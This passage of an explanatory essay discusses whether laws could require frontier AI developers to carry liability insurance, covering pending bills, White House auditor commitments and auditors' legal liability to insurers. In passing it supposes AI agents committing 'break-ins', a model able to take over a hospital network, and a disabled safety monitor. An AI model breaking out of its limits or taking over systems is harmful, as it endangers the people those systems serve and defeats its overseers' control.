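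If developers had to be insured to release their models, losing cover would be a more serious threat to the richest of them. Losing $2 billion of cover would not frighten a company as rich as Anthropic, but losing the right to release its models might. An insurer that discovered a lie could pay for past accidents and refuse to renew the policy, and the developer would have to stop releasing models until it found another insurer. If there were only one insurer in the market, refusal would be close to a ban. The insurer might hesitate to do that to a customer paying $200 million a year, and its decision would probably end up in court.

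The law would also need its own version of section 151. Otherwise, a developer could buy the required $2 billion policy with a false application, and its victims could still find after an accident that the policy was void.

### Would any current bill require insurance?

The main American proposals for outside checks on AI developers do not require insurance. Weil describes one, the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. Weil says the Act would need an amendment to connect those audits to insurance.

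California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private organisation. A new Connecticut law sets up a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. These measures could produce better information about AI systems, but they do not give the developer an insurance policy that it could lose, or give victims an insurer to claim against.

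Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. That would partly solve a problem with ordinary insurance, where the insurer keeps what it learns confidential. But a developer that expected its insurer to publish an assessment might volunteer less information, so the law would have to protect the details of vulnerabilities and unreleased models.

A mandate would also have to specify what insurers may exclude. Otherwise, a developer could comply by buying a policy that excluded its main risks. According to Allen, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to leave AI damage out of business policies by April 2026.

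### Could the White House auditors help?

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The companies are also to form internal safety teams. The promise carries out part of a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later than the auditors, by 31 January 2027.

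An insurer renewing a policy on 1 January 2027 will therefore probably know the auditor's name but not yet have an audit report. Reports that arrive later in the year could be useful, depending on what the auditors examine. An audit of internal controls might confirm that a developer has a system for recording incidents and that someone reviews it every week. The insurer also needs to know that the system records seven break-ins, and that one model can take over a hospital network. If the auditor only checks that the system exists, a developer could pass the audit and still lie about what is in it.

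The companies hire their own auditors, so Weil's objection applies. An auditor that reports seven break-ins may not get next year's contract. The insurer could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor jointly with the developer and paying part of the fee, or by making policy renewal depend on a few extra checks, such as comparing a sample of agent logs with the incident list.

The insurer may also have no claim against the auditor if the report is wrong. In 1990, the House of Lords held in *Caparo v Dickman* that a company's auditors did not owe a duty of care to investors who relied on its published accounts to buy shares. New York courts have long restricted when outsiders who rely on an audit can sue the auditor for carelessness. An insurer should therefore ask the auditor to agree in writing that the insurer may rely on the report. The auditor will probably want a limit on its liability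 in return, and perhaps a higher fee.

Even without that agreement, an audit would make it harder for an English developer to claim ignorance, because its reasonable search would normally have to include the auditor's findings. If the report mentioned a disabled monitor and the developer left that out of its presentation to the insurer, the insurer could show a court the dated report. In New York, the insurer would have to ask for the report. It should also ask for the drafts, since the developer may have persuaded the auditor to remove something.
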